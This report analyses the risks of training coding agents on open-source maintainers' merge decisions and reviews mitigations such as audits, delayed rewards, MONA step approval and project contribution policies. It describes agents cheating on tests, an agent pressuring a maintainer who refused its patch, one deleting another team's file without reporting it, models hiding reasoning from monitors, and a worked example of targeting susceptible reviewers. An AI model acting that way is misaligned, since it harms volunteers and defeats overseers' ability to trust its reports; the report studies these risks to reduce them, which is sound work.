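An agent's pull request also competes with others for a maintainer's time. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) studied how competing for approval changes a model. Two open 8-billion-parameter models wrote sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts, based on real product descriptions, candidates' biographies and news articles. Twenty simulated people compared two versions of each text. One training method taught the model to produce the version most of them preferred, and a second also taught it to predict their comments. A separate model then checked new texts for harmful content. The table gives the share it flagged before and after training with the second method.

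| Behaviour | Qwen3 | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Misrepresenting a product | 0.9%, 1.3% | 2.3%, 2.6% |
| Populist campaign rhetoric | 26.7%, 29.9% | 23.0%, 25.0% |
| Disinformation in campaign statements | 5.7%, 7.2% | 5.1%, 6.4% |
| Encouraging unsafe behaviour in posts | 1.6%, 1.9% | 1.0%, 1.4% |
| Disinformation in posts | 1.7%, 4.8% | 7.8%, 5.5% |

Nine of the ten rates rose, although the researchers had told the models to stay truthful. The paper's summary makes the increases sound more dramatic than they were. Its figure of 188.6% more disinformation is a rise from 1.7% to 4.8% in one model's posts, while the other model's posts became more accurate.

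The summary also pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different training methods. The 6.3% means simulated customers chose the trained model's pitch 56.3% of the time, rather than the 50% expected from an even contest. The method that achieved this raised misrepresentation by only 5.7%, from 2.28% of pitches to 2.41%.

With the simpler method, Qwen3's pitches won no more often than before, yet misrepresentation rose from 0.91% to 1.43%, or about five extra pitches in 1,024. This also raises doubts about the cause, since chance or a side effect of the training could explain a change that small. The study is therefore only moderate evidence that winning approval makes models less truthful.

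El and Zou also tested the sales pitches on real people, who preferred the trained Llama model's version in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%). Training on simulated approval therefore raised real approval too. A developer could train an agent on simulated maintainers, without burdening any volunteers during training, and still make it better at persuading real maintainers.

### How volunteer review differs

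Volunteer review differs from all of these settings in ways that could make the lessons of training better or worse.

| Setting | Who gives the signal | How fast it arrives | Does that person bear the consequences? | Can the system choose its reviewer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT and Meta's chatbot | The user | Usually during the conversation | Yes, but often later | No |
| Cursor Tab | The programmer | Within seconds | Yes | No, but it can show nothing |
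| Cursor Composer | The user who asked for the work | Within an hour | Yes | No |
| The two simulations | Another model | At once | No | No |
| Volunteer review | A maintainer, who may not have asked for the change | In minutes to months | Partly | Often |

Chatbot users rate answers to their own questions, often about their own lives, so agreeing with them is an easy way to please them. A maintainer who gets an unrequested patch has little reason to value flattery, so flattery is probably the part of the GPT-4o episode that applies least to coding agents. An agent would more likely learn to do whatever reassures a code reviewer, such as giving a confident account of how it tested the patch.

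Maintainers are also easier to single out than the paid raters developers often use. Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually knows nothing about the rater who will judge its answer, so it can learn only tricks that work on raters in general. A maintainer has a name and a public record of past decisions, and the matplotlib agent searched Shambaugh's record for material to use against him.

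Open projects can also let in people who want to corrupt the training. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) describes how users can exploit feedback to insert information into a model for all its other users. Anyone can start a project on GitHub and merge whatever they like, so a developer who counted every merge equally would let strangers shape what the agent learns.

A maintainer can take months to decide whether to merge a patch, and by then the developer may have replaced the version of the agent that wrote it. Jackson and colleagues warn that training on an older version's work is harder and increases the risk of overoptimisation. Cursor could correct its reward soon after noticing a problem, but an agent trained on merges might send pull requests for weeks before its developer saw a pattern.

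Slow feedback can be better informed. Jackson and colleagues expect Composer to get rarer but clearer signals from longer tasks, because the user will judge a finished result instead of a single edit. A maintainer's feedback is also clearer if they spend the time testing the patch, but not if they leave it in a queue for a month and then read it for two minutes.

Users may approve of an answer that harms them if the harm comes later. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude. They looked for answers that could distort a user's beliefs or replace the user's own judgement, for example by scripting messages to a partner. The most common type of severe case appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential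 for such harm got a thumbs-up more often than average. Some users later regretted sending messages the AI had written. The data are observational, so they do not show that users approved because of the harmful parts.

Maintainers fall somewhere between a chatbot's users and Cursor's. Like Cursor's users, they have to look after the code they accept, and many care a good deal about their projects. But a fault in merged code may stay hidden for months, and the people who use the software bear much of the harm. Cursor's gains are therefore most likely to carry over to small patches that a maintainer can check immediately. Longer or less familiar patches make it easier for approval to diverge from quality, as it did in the ChatGPT update.

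Of the systems in the table, only a pull request agent can choose who judges its work, so it could target maintainers who are open to manipulation. In an invented example, manipulation raises the chance of a merge by 50 percentage points with the 2% of maintainers who are open to it and lowers that chance by 30 points with everyone else. Manipulating everyone would lower the agent's overall merge rate by about 28 points, while manipulating only that 2% would raise it by 1 point.

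The gain depends on how reliably the agent recognises susceptible maintainers. If it identifies 75% of them but also mistakes 20% of the others for susceptible, as the model did when it had only conversation to judge from, its merge rate falls by about 5 points. To gain anything, it would have to misidentify fewer than about 2.6% of the others. But if it can choose its projects so that half of its requests go to susceptible maintainers, the same error rates raise its merge rate by about 16 points.

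An agent could do this without understanding anyone's character. A record of quick merges or a shortage of reviewers could be a cue, like a favourite colour, and a susceptible reviewer might simply be one who merges patches unread. Many agents work only on projects that their operators pick. But an agent that chooses its own projects could behave well in carefully reviewed ones and still send its worst patches to those that hardly check them. A developer who tested such an agent only on ordinary coding tasks could easily miss the difference, as the standard tests did in the experiment with 2% of users.

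## Which ways of training would reduce the risk?

A developer can learn from maintainers' decisions without rewarding an agent for every merge. In the merge-rate model, an agent can earn more reward by getting more wrong patches merged (raising a0) than by writing more correct ones (raising q). Developers have at least five ways to change this. They have tried some on coding agents and others only in much smaller settings.

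| Option | What it changes in the model | Where people have tried it |
|---|---|---|
| Combine merges with tests and expert audits | Raising a0 pays less, because fewer wrong merges earn a reward | Coding agents, for tests combined with a critic |
| Delay the reward until the consequences are known | The same, but only for faults that somebody finds | Chatbots that give shopping advice |
| Approve single steps | An early step earns nothing for raising a0 later | Two-step tasks and a small grid game |
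| Use recorded or paid reviews | Training no longer acts on volunteers' a0 and a1 | Coding agents, for recorded reviews |
| Penalise pressure and treat refusals as final | Pressure and repetition stop paying, even if they raise a0 or a1 | Simulated users, for similar filters |

### Tests and expert audits

The simplest change is to reward a merge only if the patch also passes tests. If each signal instead supplied half of the reward, a patch that failed the tests but got merged would still earn 0.5. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) examines failures that arise from combining rewards, and warns that using several reward models together reduces reward hacking but doesn't eliminate it, because the models share systematic errors.

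Training coding agents with both tests and a critic worked better than training them with tests alone, but the critic had to be accurate. Shum and colleagues found an average gap between the critic's confidence and how often it was right of 21 percentage points in the early version that made training collapse, and 8 points in the version that trained well.

Agents can also cheat on tests, and the rate varies widely between models. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, the security company Gray Swan's public record of its safety tests, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks across 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports rates from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. OpenAI and Anthropic models had the seven lowest rates, and Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs. These figures cover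 more than test suites. In one case, an agent asked to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was using and didn't report it.

AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* found that every model it examined on hacking exercises tried to cheat. A Chinese news report by 茄子 (2026), in *最新安全评估报告*, puts the five models' rates at 7.8% to 14.1%. The models did not consistently admit to cheating when asked, and they described it as wrong less than half the time, so a developer can't rely on an agent's own account. But AISI concluded that the rate depends heavily on how developers train the model, which is some reason to think they can reduce it.

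The instructions given to agents also matter. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports that 33% of agents cheated in the first round when told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted. In its review of old test records, the US standards agency NIST describes agents that solved SWE-bench Verified problems using information they were not meant to have. Rewarding a patch copied from a leaked solution teaches the agent to look for leaks, even if the patch is correct.

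Audits could catch some of what tests miss. The developer would pay independent experts to examine a random sample of merged patches, preferably without the agent's description, so that persuasive writing couldn't affect the verdict. Let s be the share of merges they audit, d the share of wrong patches they recognise, and F the penalty for each one they find. Then:

average reward for a wrong merge = 1 − s·d·F

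If experts audit one merge in 20 and recognise 80% of the wrong ones, a penalty of 25 points makes a wrong merge worth nothing on average. But experts may also reject correct patches. If they reject 5% of them, a correct merge is still worth about 0.94 points on average. If they reject 32%, the share of previously merged human patches that METR's reviewers rejected, it is worth only 0.6. Auditors should therefore look for definite faults rather than judge whether they would have merged the patch themselves.

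Rare, heavy penalties also make training erratic, since most wrong merges escape the audit and earn the full point. Audits may be more useful for measuring how many merges are wrong. In the earlier example, wrong patches make up 20% of merges at the start and 36% once the agent has learned to persuade maintainers. Auditing 400 merges would estimate either share to within about 5 percentage points, provided the experts recognised the faults, so the developer could notice the rise and stop training.

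Expert checks take time. AISI reviews agents' records by hand before publishing results on their abilities, and says the extra work slows it down. Software can do part of the job if the developer plants opportunities to cheat that leave a clear trace. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) did this with a benchmark of coding tasks, so that cheating could be counted without human or AI judges. An agent that recognises the planted opportunities could avoid them and still cheat in other ways.

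### Rewards that wait for the consequences

A developer could delay the reward until it is clear whether a patch survived, was reverted or caused a bug. The table uses the three agents from the merge-rate model and assumes that projects catch half of all wrong merges in time. A caught merge earns nothing in one version and loses a point in the other.

| Agent | Correct and wrong merges per 100 | Reward at the merge | Caught merges earn 0 | Caught merges lose 1 |
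|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 40 and 10 | 50 | 45 | 40 |
| Better engineering | 48 and 8 | 56 | 52 | 48 |
| Better persuasion | 45 and 25 | 70 | 57.5 | 45 |

Cancelling the reward for wrong merges that are caught isn't enough here, because the persuasive agent still earns the most reward. Projects would have to catch about 82% of wrong merges before better engineering earned as much reward as persuasion. If the agent also loses a point for each caught merge, the figure falls to 41%.

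Real projects may catch far fewer than that. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) followed 4,505 merged agent requests for 30 days and found a verified follow-up fix for 203 of them, or 4.5%. In the same projects, the odds of such a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents' requests as for people's (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39). If 20% of merges were wrong, as at the start of the example, and every fix repaired a wrong one, projects would have caught fewer than a quarter of the wrong merges. A developer would then have to deduct about 2.7 points for each one caught for engineering to earn as much reward as persuasion. The right penalty is unknown because it depends on the true share of wrong merges, which is also unknown.

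Possible fixes followed 22.9% of the requests, a much higher share than verified fixes. A developer who treated every possible fix as proof of a fault would wrongly penalise about four patches for every one that needed a fix. Waiting 30 days for each version's results would also limit the developer to about 12 rounds of training a year, while Cursor can update Composer every five hours. Half of the fixes made within 30 days came in the first week, so a shorter wait would be a reasonable compromise.

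Survival is hard to measure. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, followed 854,139 lines from 2,802 merged requests and analysed them in 88 ways. For Devin, 15 of 22 comparisons across projects suggested that its lines were changed sooner than people's. Only 3 did so after the researchers accounted for lines in the same project often changing together, about as many as chance alone would produce.

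They also found that Xia and Miller's result, that agents' code needs more corrective changes, depends on the method used to identify corrections. Simple keyword rules agreed with human labels much less closely than language models did. A developer would face the same choice of method when deciding which later changes should cancel an agent's reward.

The best experimental evidence for delayed feedback comes from chatbots. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained chatbots to advise customers who needed a product with a particular feature, such as a television with 8K resolution. The chatbot could see the features of three products, but the customer had to ask about them. One version learned from ratings that simulated customers gave straight after the conversation. The other learned from ratings they gave after choosing what to buy and finding out whether it had the feature they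 needed. The researchers tested both versions on 200 people.

| Result | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average benefit to the customer | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Customers who regretted their purchase | 64% | 23% |

The benefit was −1 for an unsuitable product, 0 for buying nothing and up to 1 for the cheapest suitable one. In one example, the first chatbot falsely claimed that two products had 8K resolution, while the second said that none did. People liked the two chatbots about equally at first, so immediate ratings would not have shown which one was misleading them.

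Liang and colleagues used a language model to simulate the outcomes during training instead of waiting for real ones. They argue that even an inaccurate simulation helps, because the chatbot's advice can't distort it. For code, a developer could run a patch on realistic work and show the reviewer the result before asking for a decision. But a fault in a program may appear only under conditions that nobody thought to simulate, whereas a simulation can easily check whether a television has a certain feature.

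A delayed reward can also favour faults that take longer to surface. An agent would get more reward by leaving a fault in a rarely used function than in one that everybody runs, and by working on neglected projects, where even bad code can survive for years because nobody is free to fix it.

### Approval for single steps

A developer can instead reward each step according to whether it looks sensible in advance. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose this as a defence against plans that earn a high reward only when several steps work together. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". In ordinary reinforcement learning, the value of a step includes all the rewards that follow from it. In MONA, it is:

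value of a step = its immediate reward + the overseer's approval

The overseer, who may be a person or another model, judges how useful each step is likely to be later. Later rewards don't count in training, but the overseer's approval can still encourage the agent to prepare for later steps.

Farquhar and colleagues compared this with ordinary training on three tasks.

| Task | What ordinary training taught | What MONA taught |
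|---|---|---|
| Write tests for a program, then write the program | To write correct but very easy tests, which bad code could pass | To write more useful tests and better code |
| Rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decide on the new version | To convey the nationality through the tone of the summary | To decide without it |
| Push one box into a hole on a grid while a camera watches | To block the camera and push in two boxes | To push in one box |

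The first two tasks used Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and had only two steps. For the coding task, the researchers told the model to act as a bad programmer, to leave room for improvement through training. The agent trained with MONA earned less reward than the agent trained the ordinary way but did better on separate, high-quality tests. In the loan task, nationality predicted the right answer every time and the applicant's cash flow did so 70% of the time, so an agent could get a very high score only by breaking the rule. For the grid task, *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports from the published data that the cheating rate was 91.5% with ordinary training and zero with MONA.

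For pull requests, the steps could be choosing an issue, writing the patch, testing it, describing it and answering comments. An overseer with the agent's full record could approve a description for being accurate and complete, whether or not the maintainer merged the patch. The agent would gain nothing from choosing weak tests early to make its description more convincing later, or from earning trust with easy patches to get a bad one merged.

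MONA can't prevent cheating that takes only one step, such as writing a misleading sentence in a description, so the developer still needs an overseer who can recognise it. The agent has an incentive to mislead the overseer too, so MONA moves the problem away from volunteers but doesn't remove it. The overseer can, however, have more time and information than volunteers do.

MONA also lowers performance, because an agent trained with it is unlikely to learn a good strategy whose value the overseer can't see. Farquhar and colleagues gave the example of a move by the Go program AlphaGo that experts first took for a blunder. They did not recommend MONA for early 2025 systems and advised developers to improve their monitoring first.

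The overseer is also hard to automate. When Heath replaced the ideal overseer with a trained one, the agent still didn't cheat, but it did what the designers intended in only 11.9% of runs, compared with 99.9% under the ideal overseer. Those agents trained for at most a few thousand steps, while the original experiments used about a million, so longer training might have improved the result or brought the cheating back.

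MONA also conflicts with delayed rewards. Farquhar and colleagues tried basing approval on outcomes by having a fixed copy of the model finish the loan task. The agent learned to influence that copy through the tone of its summary, and the cheating returned. They therefore think approval should depend on whether a plan looks good in advance. An overseer trained to predict merges would have a similar problem, because its approval would reflect what persuaded maintainers in the past.

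Delayed feedback helps when a reviewer can't yet see a fault, which is the main danger with a convincing wrong patch, while step approval is more useful against a long campaign to win a maintainer's trust. A developer could train on step approval and use later outcomes only to check whether the training worked.

### Recorded and paid reviews

Agents trained on reviewers' past decisions, as in the earlier examples of imitation and similarity scores, don't target volunteers during training. Developers have tried this option more than any other on coding agents, though it can pass on those reviewers' mistakes.

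Results from the OpenHands critic suggest that developers should train on more than reviewers' final decisions. Wang and colleagues also trained versions of the critic to recognise 24 signs of trouble, including insufficient testing, unrequested changes and user frustration. On benchmark problems that agents solved only some of the time, a critic trained on merges alone picked a correct attempt 57.1% of the time, about the same as random choice (57.9%). Adding the 24 signs raised this to 72.1%, even though the critic became worse at predicting merges. The signs therefore seem to have provided information about the quality of work that the merge records lacked.

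Such a critic needs a lot of data. Shum and colleagues found that critics generally needed more than 20,000 labelled examples to keep improving results as they chose among more attempts. Critics trained on fewer than 5,000 sometimes made worse choices when they had more attempts to compare. Wang and colleagues had 8,203 training examples with a merge outcome and 4,266 with a survival score. Their task was different, but the small number of examples may help explain why their critic learned so little from those labels alone.

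Review comments could fill part of the gap, but most merged agent pull requests needed no visible work from a reviewer, and many rejections come with no explanation. Comments also bring back the problem of persuasion. The survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) reports that Joshi and Kahani's predictor of pull request outcomes did better when it focused on the discussion. The agent writes part of that discussion, so an agent trained against such a predictor could raise its score by writing more persuasive replies.

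Paid reviewers could judge new patches instead, in a private copy of the project. They would have agreed to take part, and the developer could give them enough time, mix in patches with known faults to check their accuracy, and remove the agent's description. Suppose a developer wants 20,000 reviews, the amount of data that worked for Shum and colleagues, and each takes 15 minutes. That is 5,000 hours of work, which would cost $500,000 at an assumed $100 an hour. A large AI company could easily afford this, but an independent operator probably couldn't.

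Paying reviewers spares volunteers' time but doesn't guarantee accurate approval, as the paid evaluators in the experiment by Wen and colleagues showed. The experiment's control condition, which rewarded correctness, largely avoided the problem, so paid reviewers would be most useful alongside strong tests. The reviewers would also need to know the project, because an outsider is unlikely to notice that a patch duplicates an existing function. An agent that learned to persuade paid reviewers could also use the same methods on volunteers after its release.

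### Penalties for pressure

A developer can also give the lowest score to any attempt in which the agent contacts a maintainer outside the review discussion, makes personal remarks or resubmits a refused patch, even if the patch is later merged. Because pressure rarely works, the developer wouldn't have to detect every case. Suppose a merge scores 1, a refusal scores 0 and detected pressure scores -1. If pressure reverses 5% of refusals, accepting a refusal scores higher on average than applying pressure as long as the developer detects at least one case in 20. If pressure worked half the time, the developer would have to detect more than one in three.

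Discarding these attempts would be simpler than penalising them but riskier, as Cursor found with invalid tool calls. If an agent lost a point when a maintainer refused its patch, but an insult removed the attempt from the data, the agent might learn to insult maintainers who were about to refuse.

If a refusal is final, no later version of the patch can earn a reward. This removes the gain from sending a wrong patch five times, but it can also stop an agent from improving a good one. The developer could allow a new version when a maintainer asks for it. The rule on outside contact needs exceptions too, since many projects want people to report security faults privately.

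Penalties may teach an agent to hide its conduct. *Proof-of-Use* (2025) warns that monitoring a model's intermediate reasoning can lead it to disguise that reasoning or trick the monitor. Farquhar and colleagues compare training against a weak monitor to treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, because the remaining misconduct is the kind the monitor can't detect. An agent penalised for personal remarks might switch to polite complaints about delay, or use an account the developer doesn't know about.

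The loan experiment shows that training can teach a model to pass on hidden information, but it is weak evidence that a monitor's penalty caused the hiding. The agent hid the nationality from a monitor that penalised any mention of it, but it also hid it when the researchers once reversed the penalty by accident and rewarded mentions. They think the model already tended to avoid the subject.

Developers can reduce the danger by checking what an agent does and leaving its written reasoning out of the reward. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that some researchers favour putting less training pressure on that reasoning so that it stays informative, even if performance suffers somewhat. The reasoning would still be incomplete evidence, because the models AISI tested often cheated without mentioning it there. Developers could also keep one monitor out of training and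 use it only to check whether misconduct is falling or just becoming harder to see.

Penalising one agent for a cheat may not stop others from copying it. In Vaid's experiments, agents could read their teammates' earlier submissions. After an AI reviewer had rejected a cheat, 34% of the agents who saw it cheated anyway, and when the researchers simply labelled a cheat as rejected, most agents copied it. If agents share notes about past pull requests, developers should delete any record of a successful trick or a campaign against a maintainer rather than mark it as forbidden, which could still give other agents the idea.

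## What can volunteer projects do, and what are their reviewers owed?

Volunteer projects can't control how developers train agents, but they can set rules about which pull requests they accept and from whom. They adopt these rules mainly to protect their reviewers' time. The rules also affect what an agent would learn from a merge or refusal, sometimes for the worse.

Most written rules on AI date from 2026. *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli, 2026) found policies in 245 of the 2,000 most popular GitHub projects and added 36 from other well-known projects and organisations. Of these 281 policies, 83.3% permit or encourage AI-written code and 14.9% forbid it. But 67.3% require a high level of human involvement, such as reviewing and testing the code, and 48.8% require contributors to disclose their use of AI. *You can contribute if you* (Robles, 2026) found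 that projects want to protect maintainers' attention, keep somebody accountable for each change and leave room for newcomers to learn.

Few people have measured whether AI policies work. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* cites a study by Chen and colleagues in which projects with explicit AI policies saw more disclosure and fuller discussion during review. This association may not be causal, since projects that write policies may already be better organised.

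### Limits on open requests

In early 2026, GitHub began letting maintainers turn off pull requests or accept them only from collaborators, the people a project has authorised to change its code. In June, GitHub (2026) added a limit on how many pull requests each outsider can have open in a project at once. Drafts don't count towards the limit, and maintainers can exempt people they trust. An August update lets an organisation set one limit for all its projects (GitHub, *Set pull request limits at the organization level*, 2026).

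In GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise*, three maintainers praise the limits, and one says they have made his team want to review requests again. The post gives no figures for the limits' effect, so its claim that they reduce noise is based only on testimony that GitHub selected.

Apache DataFusion allows outsiders three open requests each. It refuses work from fully autonomous agents, and its maintainers now close requests quickly when the sender ignores comments or answers with what looks like unedited AI text. The number of open requests was still climbing in December, according to Lamb. The clearest improvement came from moving most of the automatic tests to contributors' own copies of the project, where they use the contributors' computing allowance. The wait for tests in the main project fell from hours on the worst days to minutes.

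A limit on open requests gives an agent a reason to be selective even if its developer sets no penalty for rejected requests. In the earlier example, a hundred careless requests brought 10 merges and ten careful ones brought 8. If a project takes ten days to decide on each request, an agent limited to three open requests can submit about nine a month. Nine careful requests would bring about 7 merges, and nine careless ones about 1.

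The limit also has side effects. An unanswered request now takes up one of the agent's slots, so the agent gains more than before by pressing for a decision or by sending small patches that maintainers can decide on quickly. Because the limit applies to each project separately, an account active in 20 projects with DataFusion's rule could have 60 requests open. GitHub says it is exploring controls that work across projects.

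Chiang (2026), in *Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects*, reports that on 28 October GitHub added automatic exemptions for accounts that have reached a certain age or had a certain number of requests merged in the project. This saves maintainers from keeping lists of trusted people, but it rewards an agent for looking established. An agent could earn the exemption with a few typo fixes, or an operator could let accounts age. A person sending a first patch can't do either quickly. Chiang argues that such limits reduce volume but don't solve the problem of trust, because the malicious versions of xz came from an account the project already trusted.

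### Requiring a person who understands the change

Matplotlib requires that a person understand each change. This rule led it to refuse a contribution from an AI agent, which then attacked the refusal. NumPy's *AI Policy* similarly requires contributors to that Python library to be able to explain their code. They must also disclose any use of AI and may not use it to generate comments or descriptions. OpenInfra, a foundation for open source infrastructure, refuses autonomous submissions unless a person is accountable for them, because otherwise nobody would be there to maintain the work.

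If contributors follow NumPy's rule, a merge becomes a better training signal, because the agent no longer writes the description or the replies to reviewers. The contributor may also catch faults before a volunteer sees them. The agent's developer would still have to separate the agent's work from the contributor's, since a merge could reflect the contributor's good explanation of the agent's mediocre patch.

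The weakness is that maintainers have to infer understanding from what the contributor writes, and an agent can write that too. Disclosure has the same problem. According to LWN, a news site that covers Linux and free software, Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of the data-transfer tool curl, added a form asking people who reported security faults whether they had used AI. It worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting it. When he banned people, they could return with a new account the next day. Among the "slop" requests that Raskin and colleagues examined, only about 1% of authors disclosed their use of AI after a maintainer asked.

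Rewarding an agent for merges could make this worse. Suppose maintainers merge 30% of its patches when it discloses that an AI wrote them and 50% when they believe a person did. If they reject every patch they catch with undisclosed AI use, the agent still gets more patches merged by hiding it, unless they catch at least 40% of cases. Projects could weaken this incentive by treating disclosed AI work no more harshly than other work of the same quality, but many adopted disclosure rules because they wanted to treat AI work differently.

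### Vouching and closed projects

Some projects decide who may contribute before they look at any code. Ghostty, a terminal program, requires a maintainer to vouch for each new contributor, who may then send requests without asking again. Robles and German (2026) point out in *Open Source Stewardship Communities* that people tend to vouch for people like themselves, so the system may narrow the pool of future maintainers.

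An agent trained on merges in such a project would first have to win a person's endorsement. This requirement encourages useful participation in discussions, but also cultivating a relationship with one maintainer, as the xz attacker did. The merge record would omit the people turned away, so a developer would see a high acceptance rate and might mistake it for high quality.

Human newcomers could lose a lot. Research cited in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* found that casual contributors made up 49% of the contributors to popular GitHub projects but only 1.7% of the commits, or recorded changes. A project that excludes them loses little code at first but may lose much more later, because some occasional contributors become maintainers. The reviewers surveyed for the same paper put more weight on how newcomers took part in the current review than on their profiles alone. That is fairer to beginners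 than judging them by account age, though an agent can also answer comments promptly.

Other projects have stopped accepting outside code. *PRs NOT Welcome* (MacManus, 2026) describes how the maintainers of Flue, a framework for building agents, automatically close every outside pull request and turn it into an issue or a discussion. The drawing tool tldraw also refuses outside pull requests, and OpenAI's Codex project accepts code by invitation only. The web browser Ladybird accepts no code from the public, though *Agents on the Patch Path* (2026) cautions that AI may not be the only reason for the policy.

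Many of these maintainers use agents themselves. Robles and German argue that once a maintainer understands a problem, directing an agent to fix it may take less effort than reviewing a stranger's fix. The company Vercel built a group of agents for its AI SDK, a toolkit for AI applications, which had a backlog of almost 800 pull requests. Vercel says that within four weeks the agents were writing 25–35% of the pull requests it merged. Those figures don't show whether the code was good.

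A project like Flue closes every outside pull request regardless of quality, so those decisions provide no useful training signal. The informative decisions are now about work by the maintainers' own agents, which is reviewed by the person who asked for it, as at Cursor. An outside agent can still influence what a closed project builds by writing persuasive issues, but it can't earn a merge that way.

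### When curl stopped paying

A bug bounty pays people who report security faults. Curl's programme resembled a reward for acceptance without a penalty for rejection, since a confirmed report earned money and a rejected one lost its author only the time spent writing it, most of which AI removed. According to Chiang, the programme had confirmed 87 vulnerabilities since 2019 and paid more than $100,000, but the share of reports that were genuine fell from over 15% in earlier years to below 5% from 2025.

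Stenberg announced the closure in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026), and the programme stopped on 31 January. TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop* quotes the project's explanation that a bounty gave people "too strong incentives" to invent problems. In *High-Quality Chaos* (April 2026), Stenberg reported that the junk had gone and that 15–16% of reports were genuine again. But reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate.

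Ending the bounty may have improved the quality of reports to curl, but the tools had improved at the same time. Maintainers of many other projects told Stenberg that they saw the same trend towards more and better reports, which points to the tools as the main cause. The rise in volume also shows that many people will send reports without being paid, so ending the bounty did not reduce how much curl's volunteers had to read.

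In July, curl's maintainers stopped accepting vulnerability reports for a month. *What the bliss taught us* (2026) describes their relief and the time they regained for reviewing pull requests. Paying customers kept their support during the break, but no new company signed up. So curl's commercial users were not worried enough about the missing volunteer work to pay for a replacement.

### Two experiments on people who had not agreed

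Projects can refuse an agent's requests, but they can't tell whether a developer is using their decisions as a training reward. Two earlier disputes were about researchers who used volunteers' reactions without telling them.

In August 2020, researchers at the University of Minnesota sent patches to Linux developers under false names to see whether reviewers would accept deliberately flawed code. Slashdot's *Linux Stops Reverting Most University of Minnesota Patches, Admits Good Faith* reports that they sent five patches from two invented accounts. The university's ethics board had decided that the work was not research on human subjects. The dispute began in April 2021, when Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer, received poor patches from the same university and took them for another experiment. He called for a ban on the university's contributions and a review of everything it had sent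 before.

The later patches turned out to be honest work. According to TechRadar's *Linux review board says rogue researchers did not successfully insert buggy patches*, none of the deliberately flawed code had reached the main version of Linux. The experiment still took up a great deal of volunteers' and employees' time. A reader commenting on LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021) counted 85 developers who helped check the university's past patches. The researchers apologised and withdrew their paper. In the University of Minnesota's *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021), the department called the project "inappropriately designed".

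Researchers at the University of Zurich ran the other experiment on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue against their opinions. From November 2024 to March 2025, they posted more than a thousand comments without disclosing that an AI had written them, which broke the forum's rules. Some accounts posed as a rape survivor or a trauma counsellor. For some comments, a model guessed a user's age, sex and politics from old posts and tailored the argument to them.

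Forum members award a "delta" to anyone who changes their mind, and the researchers used deltas to measure persuasion. They had also trained one version of their AI on past comments that earned deltas. The case therefore involved both kinds of acceptance signal discussed here: past approvals used for training, and live approval from unpaid people. However, the researchers did not feed the live results back into the model.

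A faculty ethics committee had warned in advance that the study was exceptionally challenging. It advised the researchers to tell participants as much as possible and to follow the platform's rules, but its advice was not binding. The researchers told the moderators only after collecting the data, and the moderators made the experiment public in April 2025. The university formally warned the lead researcher and said its committee would examine such studies more strictly. Reddit banned the accounts and threatened legal action, and the researchers decided not to publish.

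In both cases an ethics body reviewed the work and did not stop it, and the people affected then forced the researchers to abandon publication. The researchers also lied, in one case about the purpose of a patch and in the other about the identity of a commenter. A developer who openly sends an agent's best work and records the outcome does neither. The cases are better precedents for an agent that has learned to send convincing wrong patches. Nobody would have planned the deception, but a maintainer would receive much the same thing as the Linux reviewers did, and a developer who knew about it could hardly claim to be sending the patches in good faith.

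### Public data or unpaid work?

People who see no problem with training on merges can point out that maintainers make their decisions in public, on a site built for sharing them. Researchers already study those decisions without asking the maintainers. *Who Finishes the Job?*, for instance, used public pull requests and lists both ethical approval and informed consent as "not applicable". A maintainer who reviews an agent's patch has to decide on it anyway, whatever the developer later does with the decision. And if training works, the project benefits because the next version of the agent sends better patches.

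The other side holds that live training is an experiment on maintainers rather than mere observation, because the developer sends a request to get a reaction, learns from it and sends another. On this view, maintainers also do work that the developer would otherwise have to buy. At the rates assumed earlier, 20,000 paid reviews would cost $500,000. A mentor quoted by Afroz and colleagues said of AI-written requests that "it feels like we are doing free work for robots". A maintainer usually has no agreement with the agent's developer, whereas users of a commercial assistant have accepted its terms and get the help they asked for.

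Whether better agents save maintainers more time than they take depends on how good they are. Suppose each review takes 15 minutes, each correct merge saves the project an hour, and each wrong merge creates three hours of work later. The table includes the agents from the merge-rate model and another whose patches are correct 95% of the time.

| Agent | Correct and wrong merges per 100 requests | Hours the project gains or loses |
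|---|---|---|
| At the start | 40 and 10 | −15 |
| Better engineering | 48 and 8 | −1 |
| Better persuasion | 45 and 25 | −55 |
| 95% correct | 76 and 1 | +48 |

On these invented figures, a very good agent repays the time maintainers spend reviewing its work, but a persuasive one falls far short. Repayment also depends on what the maintainer could do without the agent. If a maintainer's own agent could produce most of the same fixes, so that a correct merge saved only 15 minutes, the project would lose 9 hours per 100 requests even with the best agent in the table. The projects that review the weak early versions may not be the ones that benefit from the later ones.

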